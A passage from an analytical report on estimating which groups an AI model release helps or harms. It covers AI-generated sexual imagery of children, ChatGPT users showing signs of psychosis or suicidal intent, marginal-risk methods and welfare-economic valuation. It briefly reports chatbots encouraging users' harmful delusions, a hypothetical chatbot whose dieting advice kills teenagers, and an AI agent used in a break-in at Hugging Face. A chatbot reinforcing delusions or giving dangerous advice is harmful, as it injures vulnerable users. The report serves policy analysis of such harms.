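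Girls made up 97% of the children in the 2025 images, and Pandey reports 98% for the first half of 2026 where analysts recorded age and sex. The IWF warns that its figures may count the same child many times. The figures also depend on what analysts find, so if the IWF doubled its staff, the count would probably rise even if offenders made no more images.

### Asking the children

A survey can count the people harmed instead of files. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, including 1 in 25 children in some of these countries. In each country, UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos interviewed nationally representative samples of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or carers. Analysts then calculated the total from the national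 rates, population figures and estimates of how many children are online.

This is much closer to what a release reviewer needs, because it has a group, a denominator and a period. But in a country where the rate was 1 in 25, only about 40 of the 1,000 children answered yes, so the true rate could easily be from 3% to 5%. Some children will not tell an interviewer at home about such an image, and others don't know that one exists. A few may have answered yes because of a rumour about an image that nobody made.

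UNICEF's statement does not break the rate down by sex, and an overall rate of 4% could hide a large difference between girls and boys. If girls were four-fifths of the victims in a country with equal numbers of girls and boys, the rate would be 6.4% for girls and 1.6% for boys.

Helpline reports arrive sooner than survey results but are a poor substitute for them. British children can use the Report Remove service to have sexual images of themselves blocked or taken down. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved images that the child believed someone had faked, whether with AI or ordinary photo editing, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that the material met the legal threshold for abuse imagery in 268 of the 420 cases.

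The figures of 400 reports and 1.2 million children come from different countries and methods, so they don't estimate the same thing, but they suggest that only a small share of cases may be reported. To report an image, a child has to discover it, know that the service exists and be willing to show the image to a stranger. In a June 2024 survey of families by Internet Matters (2024), a British online safety organisation, 61% of children said they did not know or understand the word "deepfake". As awareness spreads, reports will rise even if abuse does not. In the worked example, a helpline that received 750 reports in a year would have heard from one victim in a hundred.

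The affected group also depends on which harm the reviewer is counting. Most of the AI-generated images the IWF records show girls, but in the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, 95% of reports about sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to share an intimate image, involve boys. If criminals used the photo editor for extortion, a reviewer who divided those cases by the 3 million girls and young women would be using the wrong population, because most of the victims would be boys.

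### How badly the victims fare

The evidence on severity is mostly testimony. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the charity behind the Childline helpline, says that children who call about faked images are often "frightened, ashamed, and unsure where to turn". The IWF's chief executive adds that an image makes a child vulnerable to extortion and intimidation. The IWF's 2026 report on the human impact draws on its analysts' views and excerpts from offenders' forums. These sources are credible, but helplines hear from children who sought help, and analysts see the files. Estimating the average harm would take something like following a representative group of victims for a year and comparing them with classmates who weren't targeted, which neither helplines nor analysts can do.

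The IWF also grades images in three categories of severity. In 2025, 23% of the AI-generated images were in the most severe category, compared with 15% of the other images. The grades are based on what an image shows, which may be a poor guide to how much it harms the person in it. A milder fake that circulates at a girl's school could hurt her more than a far more severe one she never learns about.

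Some of the harm falls on people who never become victims. In some of the countries that UNICEF surveyed, up to two-thirds of children worry that someone could use AI to make sexual images of them. British authorities have urged parents to keep pictures of their children off social media or share them only with private groups. In the worked example, 2.97 million members of the group escape the added abuse, but many of them may still be anxious or stop posting photographs. The fixed figure of $750 million doesn't include these losses. Each is small, but a reviewer who counts $20 gains to users should count them too.

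### When the affected group are the users

A chatbot company can see its users' conversations, so we might expect it to have better figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations show signs of serious distress. Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, even a very small percentage is a large number of people.

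| Signs in the conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several kinds of signs, so the rows do not add up to 3 million separate people. The figures are also weekly. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would be 560,000, and if they were new people each week, it would be 29 million. The actual total is between these figures and cannot be narrowed down from the weekly share alone.

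OpenAI calls these initial estimates and says its detection produces some false positives, which matter a great deal when a condition is rare. Suppose that 400,000 weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania and the system catches 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds 240,000. The total would be 560,000, the number in the table, but over 40% of the people flagged would show no such signs.

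Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that 5.2% of American adults had serious thoughts of suicide. That is far above 0.15%, but the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT protects people, because thinking about suicide is much more common than typing explicit signs of a plan in a particular week. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are in distress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites emerging evidence that people at raised risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways. If so, a chatbot would have unusually many users with psychotic symptoms even if it had no effect on them.

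Medical records are somewhat better evidence of cause, since a clinician has at least recorded a link. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of patients who received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. In 28 of 215,712 patients (0.013%), they judged that the notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. This is probably an undercount, because a case appears only if the patient and clinician discussed chatbots and someone recorded it.

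Bergson and colleagues describe their 0.013% in two incompatible ways. In the results it is a share of everyone who received mental health care, but in the discussion it is a rate among patients with a psychosis diagnosis. If one patient in twenty had such a diagnosis, the second rate would be 0.26%, twenty times higher. They also write that their figure converges with OpenAI's, which is hard to accept because OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of illness in one week, whatever the cause, while the hospital study counted, over more than three years, patients whom a chatbot seemed to have made worse.

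The study is more useful for identifying who is at risk. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, so a safeguard designed for people who already have a psychosis diagnosis would have missed most of them. But 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment, which suggests that people with any earlier mental health treatment are a better group to design for. This group was chosen after the fact from data on 28 people, all patients of a mental health service, so the finding needs checking elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

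Collections of case reports give more detail, but they don't show how common a harm is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports, 95 of them first-hand and 90 second-hand, and 102 involve delusions. The chatbot encouraged harm in 21% of first-hand reports but only 1% of second-hand ones. The person had lost insight into their condition in 22% of first-hand reports and 60% of second-hand ones. Relatives can see that someone has lost touch with reality but may never have read the chat, and people who have lost insight are the least likely to report it themselves. A reviewer who relied on only one kind of report would get a distorted view of the harm.

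### Who loses when a developer restricts or withholds a model

Two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this made it less useful or enjoyable to many users who had no such problems. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports his conclusion that OpenAI had since mitigated the serious issues and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. OpenAI estimates that for each weekly user who shows signs of psychosis or mania, there are about 1,400 who don't. This is the same pattern as in the photo editor, except that the people at risk also use the product.

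Restrictions can hurt those people too. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* cites early evidence that people do better with mental health programmes built on generative AI than on a waiting list, and surveys showing that people already use such systems for support. A chatbot that refuses to discuss despair protects some distressed users but leaves others without help. OpenAI's main alternative was to train the model to respond better. It estimates that an update cut undesirable responses by 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms. Harm may not have fallen by the same amount, and the clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

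When a developer withholds a model altogether, the people who lose out are harder to count, because they have no helpline to report the loss to. Bengio and colleagues identify groups in their discussion of poorer regions and minority languages, but they don't say how many people are affected or how severely. A reviewer should ask for both.

If a language has 4 million speakers, withholding a model's weights harms far fewer than 4 million people. It harms only those who would use the model and whom existing models serve badly, and it harms none of them if nobody would have adapted the model. Researchers without budgets may need the weights to study how a model works, but few of them could afford the hardware for one as large as Kimi K3. Withholding the weights may also delay their research by some months rather than prevent it.

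Activists under authoritarian governments are a harder case. An activist may not dare to type a question into a hosted service that keeps records, whereas a model on her own laptop sends nothing to the developer. If the alternative is arrest, withholding the model harms her as seriously as releasing it could harm anyone else. But the police looking for her can download the same model, so the reviewer would also have to count the harm that release could do to activists.

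An average can hide large gains to a small group as well as large harms. Suppose that the photo editor's 50 million users include 10,000 people with poor eyesight who cannot use existing software and could earn an extra $5,000 a year with this editor. Their gains come to $50 million of the $1,000 million total, and everyone else gains $19 instead of $20. The average is still $20, but withholding the editor would cost a small, disadvantaged group $5,000 each, and a reviewer who recorded only the average would miss them. The developer should have to show that these people exist and would use the editor, because it is as easy to pick a sympathetic group of beneficiaries after the fact as it is to pick a group of victims. Download figures are not enough evidence, because one person may download a model several times and never open it.

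## Estimating what a release adds for each group

A release decision should count only the 30,000 victims that releasing the unrestricted photo editor would add, not all 75,000, because withholding the editor would not spare the others. This marginal risk is much harder to estimate than the total. A survey could count the victims after a release, but nobody can observe the same year without the release.

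### A method in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a procedure based on threat modelling in computer security. A reviewer applies it to one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Threat. Name the misuse, the people who would commit it and the resources they have.
2. Existing risk. Find out how much of the harm happens without open models.
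3. Existing defences. List what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Marginal risk. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with closed models or older tools.
5. Ease of defence. Judge how well society could adapt to the added harm, including by using open models itself.
6. Uncertainty. State the assumptions behind the other five answers.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies these steps to seven published studies of different misuses and finds six incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but none is enough on its own to show that open models add to the harm.

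Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. One was software that searches programs for security weaknesses. They judged the added risk low because attackers had used such tools for years, there was no evidence of criminals succeeding with open models, and defenders had better access to the systems they were protecting.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable in the other case, sexual images made without consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But people could tune open models to depict a chosen person, and an unskilled user could then run the tuned version on a laptop. Kapoor and colleagues saw no feasible way to stop the open models from spreading, though they thought a crackdown on the tuned versions could work.

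They found too little evidence to reach a conclusion about biological weapons. Much of the dangerous information that models provided was already online, and two experiments had found that a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding it.

The findings on hacking and biology date from February 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then, so a reviewer today would need to apply the same method to current models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that Anthropic at first kept its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities. The company also could not rule out that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, would help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

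The method quickly gained acceptance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus on judging openness by marginal risk. OpenAI's pre-release study of its gpt-oss models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), compared them with open and closed models already available. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little once the weights were public. But Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

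Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot settle a release decision alone. It doesn't weigh added risks against added benefits, count what people lose when a developer withholds a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also estimates the added risk to society as a whole, so a reviewer concerned about a narrow group has to repeat the steps for that group.

### Added victims, group by group

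*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the harm that would occur without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimates what the models add. For the photo editor, last year's number of victims is a reasonable starting point, but because existing tools keep improving, the reviewer has to project how many people abusers would target next year if the company published nothing.

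Any error in that projection causes an equal error in the estimate of added harm. If the true baseline is 55,000 victims instead of 45,000, the release adds 20,000 victims and $500 million of losses. If it is 35,000, the release adds 40,000 victims and $1,000 million of losses, which cancel out everything the users gain. The reviewer should therefore report a range and give the evidence for each end.

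The baseline also differs between groups. Suppose again that 600,000 of the 3 million girls and young women are at secondary school, and that 18,000 of the added victims are among them. The full figures might look like this:

| | At secondary school | Others in the affected group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 600,000 | 2.4 million | 3 million |
| Victims if the company publishes | 27,000 | 48,000 | 75,000 |
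| Victims of existing tools in any case | 9,000 | 36,000 | 45,000 |
| Victims the release adds | 18,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of victims the release adds | 67% | 25% | 40% |

The difference may arise because existing tools require a payment card or some skill, which would stop more schoolchildren than adults. A reviewer who applied the overall share of 40% to the 27,000 schoolgirls would attribute 10,800 cases to the release and miss another 7,200.

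*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The release adds 3 percentage points to the yearly risk for the schoolgirls and half a point for the others.

A better editor could also do more harm to the 45,000 people whom abusers would have targeted anyway, by making the images of them more convincing. The worked example assumes no such added harm. An extra loss of $2,000 each would come to $90 million, and a reviewer who counted only new victims would miss it.

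### Ten small releases

The filtered photo editor adds 3,000 victims a year. If ten companies each publish an editor like it, the ten editors together add 30,000, as many as one unrestricted editor. Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about small increases that add up in this way.

This is easy to miss if each company compares its editor with what is already on the market. The first company adds 3,000 victims to a baseline of 45,000, an increase of 6.7%. By the tenth release the baseline has reached 72,000, so the same 3,000 is an increase of only 4.2%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that developers use inconsistent baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and their competitors' models, and warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic in which total risk rises undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations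 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the last one.

One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a fixed baseline, the tenth company would see that the group now bears 30,000 added cases a year. The reviewer also needs the figure for what the company's own decision would change, which depends on the tools available now.

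Another reply is that the increments may overlap. If the ten editors were identical, the first might add 3,000 victims and the other nine none, because anyone inclined to abuse such an editor would already have one. This is the substitution argument, which holds that withholding a model achieves little if people can get a similar one elsewhere. Some companies include a version of this argument in their safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, these companies may lower their own safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than total risk.

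The substitution argument can go badly wrong when several companies decide at about the same time. Suppose ten companies are each ready to publish the same unrestricted image editor. Each can correctly say that the other nine will publish anyway, so its own release adds no victims. All ten publish, and their marginal risks sum to zero, yet 30,000 more girls and women have sexual images made of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Counting only tools that people can already get would avoid the problem, but it may overstate how much one careful company can prevent.

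*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares AI developers to a biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That risk would be unacceptable no matter how many other laboratories were equally careless.

The arithmetic partly supports this complaint. One reader of the post described three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 96% with two developers and 99.2% with three, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points. Marginal risk can therefore look small even when total risk is extremely high. It still measures what the third developer would achieve by stopping alone, but not whether the situation is tolerable.

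### The case that open release adds little harm and much defence

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that a developer's safeguards are only one defence among many. Banks can block suspicious payments, social networks can remove content, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. The article finds little evidence that open models materially raise catastrophic risk, because these defences still work and the best models give criminals only a negligible advantage. It also cites the benefits of access, noting that people can inspect a downloaded model for hidden faults and that developers had already shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

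The claim about negligible advantages was more plausible in August 2025 than it is now. The point about other defences still matters, but more for some misuses than for others. A supplier can refuse to sell someone the materials needed to build a weapon, but a boy who wants a sexual image of a classmate needs only her photograph and the editor, and he can share the result in an encrypted chat that no moderator sees.

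Some supporters of open models accept that sexual imagery is an exception. Kapoor's co-authors include Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and researchers from Meta and Hugging Face. Of the seven studies they reviewed, only the one on child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, covered all six steps. It found that computer-generated material was still rare on the forums it examined, so existing tools could not account for a large later increase. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the arrival of open image models in 2021–2022 as "a significant step-change". Kapoor and colleagues add that the new images may overwhelm the police, so children who appear in none of the images could also suffer if investigators take longer to find them.

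The case for openness is stronger in computer security, where small organisations often have to defend themselves against better-equipped attackers. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the attacking agent ran mainly on an internal OpenAI research model that the public could not download, while the defenders relied on public weights. Open-weight models can also cost less to use. Commey cites estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute that a long simulated cyberattack exercise costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower price, both a clinic and a teenager who wanted to attack it could afford to use the model.

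Zhang doubts that open release favours defenders. An attacker needs only one way into a system, while a defender has to guard all of them, and an early poll of experts suggested that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. Finding a weakness also does not protect anyone until someone has written, tested and installed a patch. A small clinic may have no staff to do this, even with an excellent model.

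### Who would have to wait

Commey's formal model of the contest between attackers and defenders has three groups. Sophisticated attackers can seek a substitute if the developer restricts an AI model, opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get, and defenders are spread across many organisations, often with few resources.

In the model, each actor under restriction finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The yearly rate λ (lambda) is constant, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, λ is the sum of their rates. Commey's starting values for λ are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

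The chance that an actor still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Open release gives the actor the capability at once, so by that date it has added

q × e^(−λt)

where q measures how useful the capability is to that actor. If two actors find the model equally useful, release adds more for the one who would have waited longer. This is the substitution argument in mathematical form, and it favours openness when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

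Usefulness can reverse the result, as one of Commey's boundary cases shows. Here attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model:

| After one year | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of finding a substitute, λ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average wait | 6 months | 2 years |
| Chance of still having no substitute, e^(−λ) | 13.5% | 60.7% |
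| Usefulness, q | 5 | 1 |
| Capability that release adds | 0.677 | 0.607 |

Release adds slightly more for the attackers, even though most of them would have had a substitute by then anyway.

For the photo editor, suppose that a year from now 60% of would-be abusers would have an adequate tool even without the release, in line with the 45,000 victims out of 75,000. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.92. After two years the figure would be 84%, and the release would account for only 12,000 of every 75,000 victims a year. On these assumptions, withholding the editor mostly delays the abuse. Commey suggests, however, that λ may be close to zero for opportunistic attackers, in which case nearly all their abuse would be new.

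### When open release wins

To compare policies, the model adds up benefits minus harms over time, discounting later years, and subtracts a one-off penalty because nobody can recall published weights. Harm consists of a part that grows as attackers' capability rises relative to defenders' and a single figure for opportunistic misuse.

In a simplified version, Commey finds the point at which open release overtakes controlled access, meaning hosted or restricted use:

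1. Assume that sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, and measure how far controlled access beats open release.
2. Divide that lead by the total harm that these attackers could do with permanent access. Call the result θ (theta).
3. Open release wins if the attackers' λ is above ρθ/(1 − θ), where ρ (rho) is the yearly discount rate.

Commey uses a discount rate of 0.35. If θ is one half, the threshold is also 0.35, so open release is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than about three years on average. If θ is three quarters, the average wait has to be under a year. If θ is 1 or more, perhaps because opportunistic misuse is so harmful, controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If θ is zero or less, open release is better from the start.

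The photo editor could easily fall into the range where controlled access is always better. Few of its abusers are sophisticated, so the model's main argument for openness, that restriction fails to stop sophisticated abusers, barely applies.

Commey also ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including attackers' rates, the amount of misuse and the benefits of access. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy was best, first with the main input ranges and then with wider ones.

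| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Selected defenders first, then public release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Unrestricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages count the combinations that Commey chose to test. They are not probabilities, because there is no reason to think that real releases are spread evenly across those combinations. Controlled access wins only 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges but almost ties for first place with wide ones. The amount of opportunistic misuse matters even more than the width of the ranges. Within the main ranges, controlled access wins 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter for misuse and 38.2% in the highest.

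Giving selected defenders the model first works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In another of Commey's boundary cases, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, and attackers need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would barely raise that rate.

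Commey presents the inputs as illustrative and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each kind of actor takes to find a substitute and how many attackers only a public release would enable. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a reviewer needs to find out than for choosing a policy.

### Splitting the misuse figure by group

The model's figure for opportunistic misuse is a single total that doesn't show who is harmed. A reviewer can split it by group, multiplying the number of people in each group by the yearly risk that the release adds for each person and by the average loss. For the photo editor, 3 million girls and young women × 1% × $25,000 gives $750 million.

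The split matters most when a general-purpose model helps one group and harms another. Suppose the photo editor is part of a large model that also helps small hospitals stop cyberattacks, protection worth $900 million a year to their patients. Commey's method would subtract the $750 million of harm from misuse and record a net gain of $150 million before counting any other benefits. Separate lines would show a $900 million gain for patients and a $750 million loss for girls and young women, who also receive a small share of the gain as patients.

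Using a separate rate for each group can also change the total. In the earlier table, existing tools accounted for one third of the victims at secondary school and three quarters of the others. If those shares reflect how quickly abusers find substitutes, after two years the release would still be adding 12,000 victims a year among schoolgirls, but only 3,000 among the others. That makes 15,000 in total, compared with 12,000 using a single rate for all abusers. The schoolgirls' share of the added victims would rise from 60% to 80%, so withholding the editor would protect them for longer than the average suggests.

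## Valuing gains and losses and adding them up

A reviewer who knows how many people a release would help and harm still has to put the gains and losses into a common unit. Evidence for figures like the example's $20 and $25,000 is better for users than for victims, because economists can study people's choices about whether to use a product, but nobody chooses to appear in a fake sexual image.

### What a victim would pay and what she would accept

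Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to gain a benefit or avoid a loss. Willingness to accept is the least she would take to forgo the benefit or bear the loss. In theory the two should be close when little is at stake. For a grave loss they can be very far apart, because a person's means limit what she can pay but not what she can demand.

Suppose each additional victim of the unrestricted photo editor is a fifteen-year-old with $300 in savings. She could pay at most $300 to stop the image, so the harm to all 30,000 victims, measured by what they could pay, would be at most $9 million. If each would accept the image only for $50,000 or more, the same harm, measured by what they would accept, would be at least $1.5 billion, which is more than the users' entire gain.

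Asking a girl what she would pay to prevent an abusive image of her treats the abuser as entitled to make it unless she buys him off. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked Americans what they would accept to give up AI chatbots, because the respondents already had access to them. A girl already has a life without such images, so the same reasoning favours willingness to accept as the measure of her loss, and more strongly because she never agreed to the risk. People who would use an unreleased image editor don't have it yet, so the better measure of their gain is what they would pay. A company withdrawing a feature that people already used would have to ask what they would accept, which usually gives a larger figure.

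Researchers could also survey people about the risk instead of the harm. Each member of the affected group would name the smallest yearly payment for which she would accept a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a victim. If each of the 3 million girls and young women named $250, the total would be $750 million, as in the example. Above $333 each, the total would exceed the users' gain.

Some potential victims would refuse any sum. In the chatbot survey, 12% of respondents turned down even the highest offer, $500 for a month without chatbots, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues left any value above $500 out of their total, which makes their estimate cautious. A similar cap on victims' answers could decide whether the release passed, but without a cap, one person who refused every offer would make the total infinite. Many of the victims surveyed would be children, and it is doubtful that a child, or a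 parent on her behalf, could agree to such a risk for money.

### What users gain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues produced the first estimates of the consumer surplus from generative AI, which is its value to consumers beyond what they pay for it. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gave them a demand curve, and the area under it gave an average value of $124.50 a month. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?*, the project's online tracker, that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the average user's valuation had fallen slightly since March.

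A benefit that looks diffuse may go mostly to a minority of keen users. The median value that users place on chatbots is much lower than the average. Half of them would give up chatbots for a month for about $11 or less, and that half accounts for under 5% of the total surplus. If gains from the photo editor were equally uneven, half of its users would gain less than $2 each, even though the total would still be $1,000 million.

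A reviewer can't apply these figures directly to a release, because the survey asked about losing every chatbot at once and a release adds one model to a market that already has many. People who used several tools did not value access measurably more than people who used one, which may mean that the tools are close substitutes. A reviewer who counts only the victims a release adds should also count only the gains it adds. If the 50 million users already had an editor worth $15 a year to them, a new one worth $20 would add $5 each, or $250 million in total. The unrestricted release would then fail by $500 million.

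The surplus figures also leave out harm to other people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study is not a full welfare analysis, and mention digital addiction and lost expertise among the effects they did not count. Their estimate can help measure what users gain, but it can't show that chatbots do more good than harm.

There is no sound estimate of how much value releasing a model's weights adds over keeping the same model on a company's servers. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), estimated that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and at least as good. That estimate covers savings from open models that already exist, so a reviewer can't use it to value one more release. Commey includes privacy, outside auditing, competition and local control among the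 benefits of openness, but assumes a value for them instead of measuring it.

### Prices for deaths and for intimate-image abuse

Governments routinely put a price on preventing deaths. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $13.2 million in 2023. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's guide to appraising public projects, calls its version the value of a prevented fatality. It stresses that this is the value of a small change in risk, not the value of a life.

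If each death is valued at $13.2 million, the loss from sixty teenagers who died after following a chatbot's dieting advice would be $792 million. Gains of $20 each to 40 million users would total $800 million, slightly more than the loss.

The price put on a risk of death becomes less reliable as the risk becomes more concentrated. A person who would accept $130 for a 1 in 100,000 risk of death might well refuse $1.3 million for a 1 in 10 risk, although the price per unit of risk is the same. HM Treasury uses values averaged from representative samples of the population and does not intend them for emergencies or rescues.

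Nothing comparable exists for intimate-image abuse. Courts award money for it, but the amounts vary enormously. Under a 2022 US federal law, a person can claim $150,000 from someone who disclosed her intimate image without her consent, and she doesn't have to prove how much she lost. In *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), the High Court in London awarded about £97,000 to a woman whose partner had secretly filmed her and posted the images online. That year, a Texas jury awarded $1.2 billion to a woman whose former boyfriend had spread intimate images of her, including $1 billion to punish him.

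The photo editor's 30,000 additional victims would lose a total of $4.5 billion if each loss were valued at $150,000. But legislators set such sums partly to deter abusers and make suing worthwhile. Few victims go to court, and both awards concerned real images.

Researchers can use surveys of life satisfaction to avoid asking anyone to name a price. They compare people who have suffered a misfortune with similar people who haven't. The British unit, the WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Treasury guidance from 2021 valued it at £13,000 in 2019 prices. A victim who lost a point and a half for a year would therefore lose £19,500, close to the $25,000 in the example. That loss is an assumption, because there is no sound estimate of how far such an image lowers a victim's life satisfaction or for how long.

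A reviewer could borrow a figure from another crime, since the Home Office publishes estimates of the social cost of different offences. The Green Book allows analysts to use existing estimates like these if they check that the original studies resemble their own case. A figure for physical assaults might be too high for an image that disappears within a day and too low for one that keeps resurfacing as a woman moves from job to job.

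A reviewer without a sound figure for the average loss per added victim can calculate how large that loss would have to be to change the decision. HM Treasury calls this a switching value. Releasing the unrestricted editor is better than no release if the average loss is below $33,333, and releasing the filtered editor is better than no release if it is below $300,000. The unrestricted editor gives users $100 million more than the filtered one but adds another 27,000 victims, so it is the better choice of the two only if the average loss is below about $3,700. A reviewer may not know whether $25,000 or $150,000 is closer to the truth and still be confident that the loss exceeds $3,700.

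### When the winners could pay the losers

The most cautious rule for combining gains and losses is the Pareto test, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change passes if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Releasing the photo editor fails because of its victims. But if the company had already planned the release, cancelling it would also fail, because 50 million people would each lose $20. Almost every release decision has some losers either way, so the Pareto test can rarely rank the options.

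The Kaldor-Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, is weaker because it requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. Users of the unrestricted editor could pay $15 each to cover the victims' $750 million and still keep $5 each, or $250 million in total. The release therefore passes, even if the users pay nothing and every victim bears her full loss.

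Defenders of unweighted sums can accept that losers matter. Their best argument is that if governments and companies always choose the option with the largest net gain, and different people lose each time, most people should gain more than they lose over many decisions. A rule that protected the losers of every decision would block many of these gains.

How well this works depends on the size of the losses and who bears them. If a hundred releases like the unrestricted editor each had victims scattered at random among all 300 million people, the average person would gain $333 and lose $250. But about 1% of people would become victims, and nearly all of them would end up more than $24,000 worse off, so large, rare losses don't balance out across people even when they fall at random. If the victims of all hundred releases instead came from the same group of 3 million people, about 63% of the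 group would become victims at least once, and the average member would still gain $333 but lose $25,000. Real image abuse is closer to this second pattern, since most of its victims are women and girls whichever tool the abusers use.

The other main argument is that taxes and benefits are a better way to help people who are badly off. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that legal rules should be designed for efficiency, with redistribution left to the income tax. If a reviewer protects a poorer group by rejecting a release with a net gain of $250 million, society loses money that the state could have taxed and given to that group.

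This argument is reasonable for a release that slightly raises everyone's electricity bill, because the loss is money and tax officials know people's incomes. But they don't know which girls and women have had sexual images made of them. If the government taxed the users and shared $750 million equally among the 3 million girls and young women, each would receive $250, or 1% of an additional victim's loss. Money also can't take an image out of circulation. And the company deciding on the release can't tax anyone, so its reviewer would be relying on a transfer that may never happen.

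### Weighting losses by income

An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. A distributional weight builds this into the sum by multiplying each gain or loss according to the income of the person who receives or bears it:

weight = (average income ÷ own income)^η

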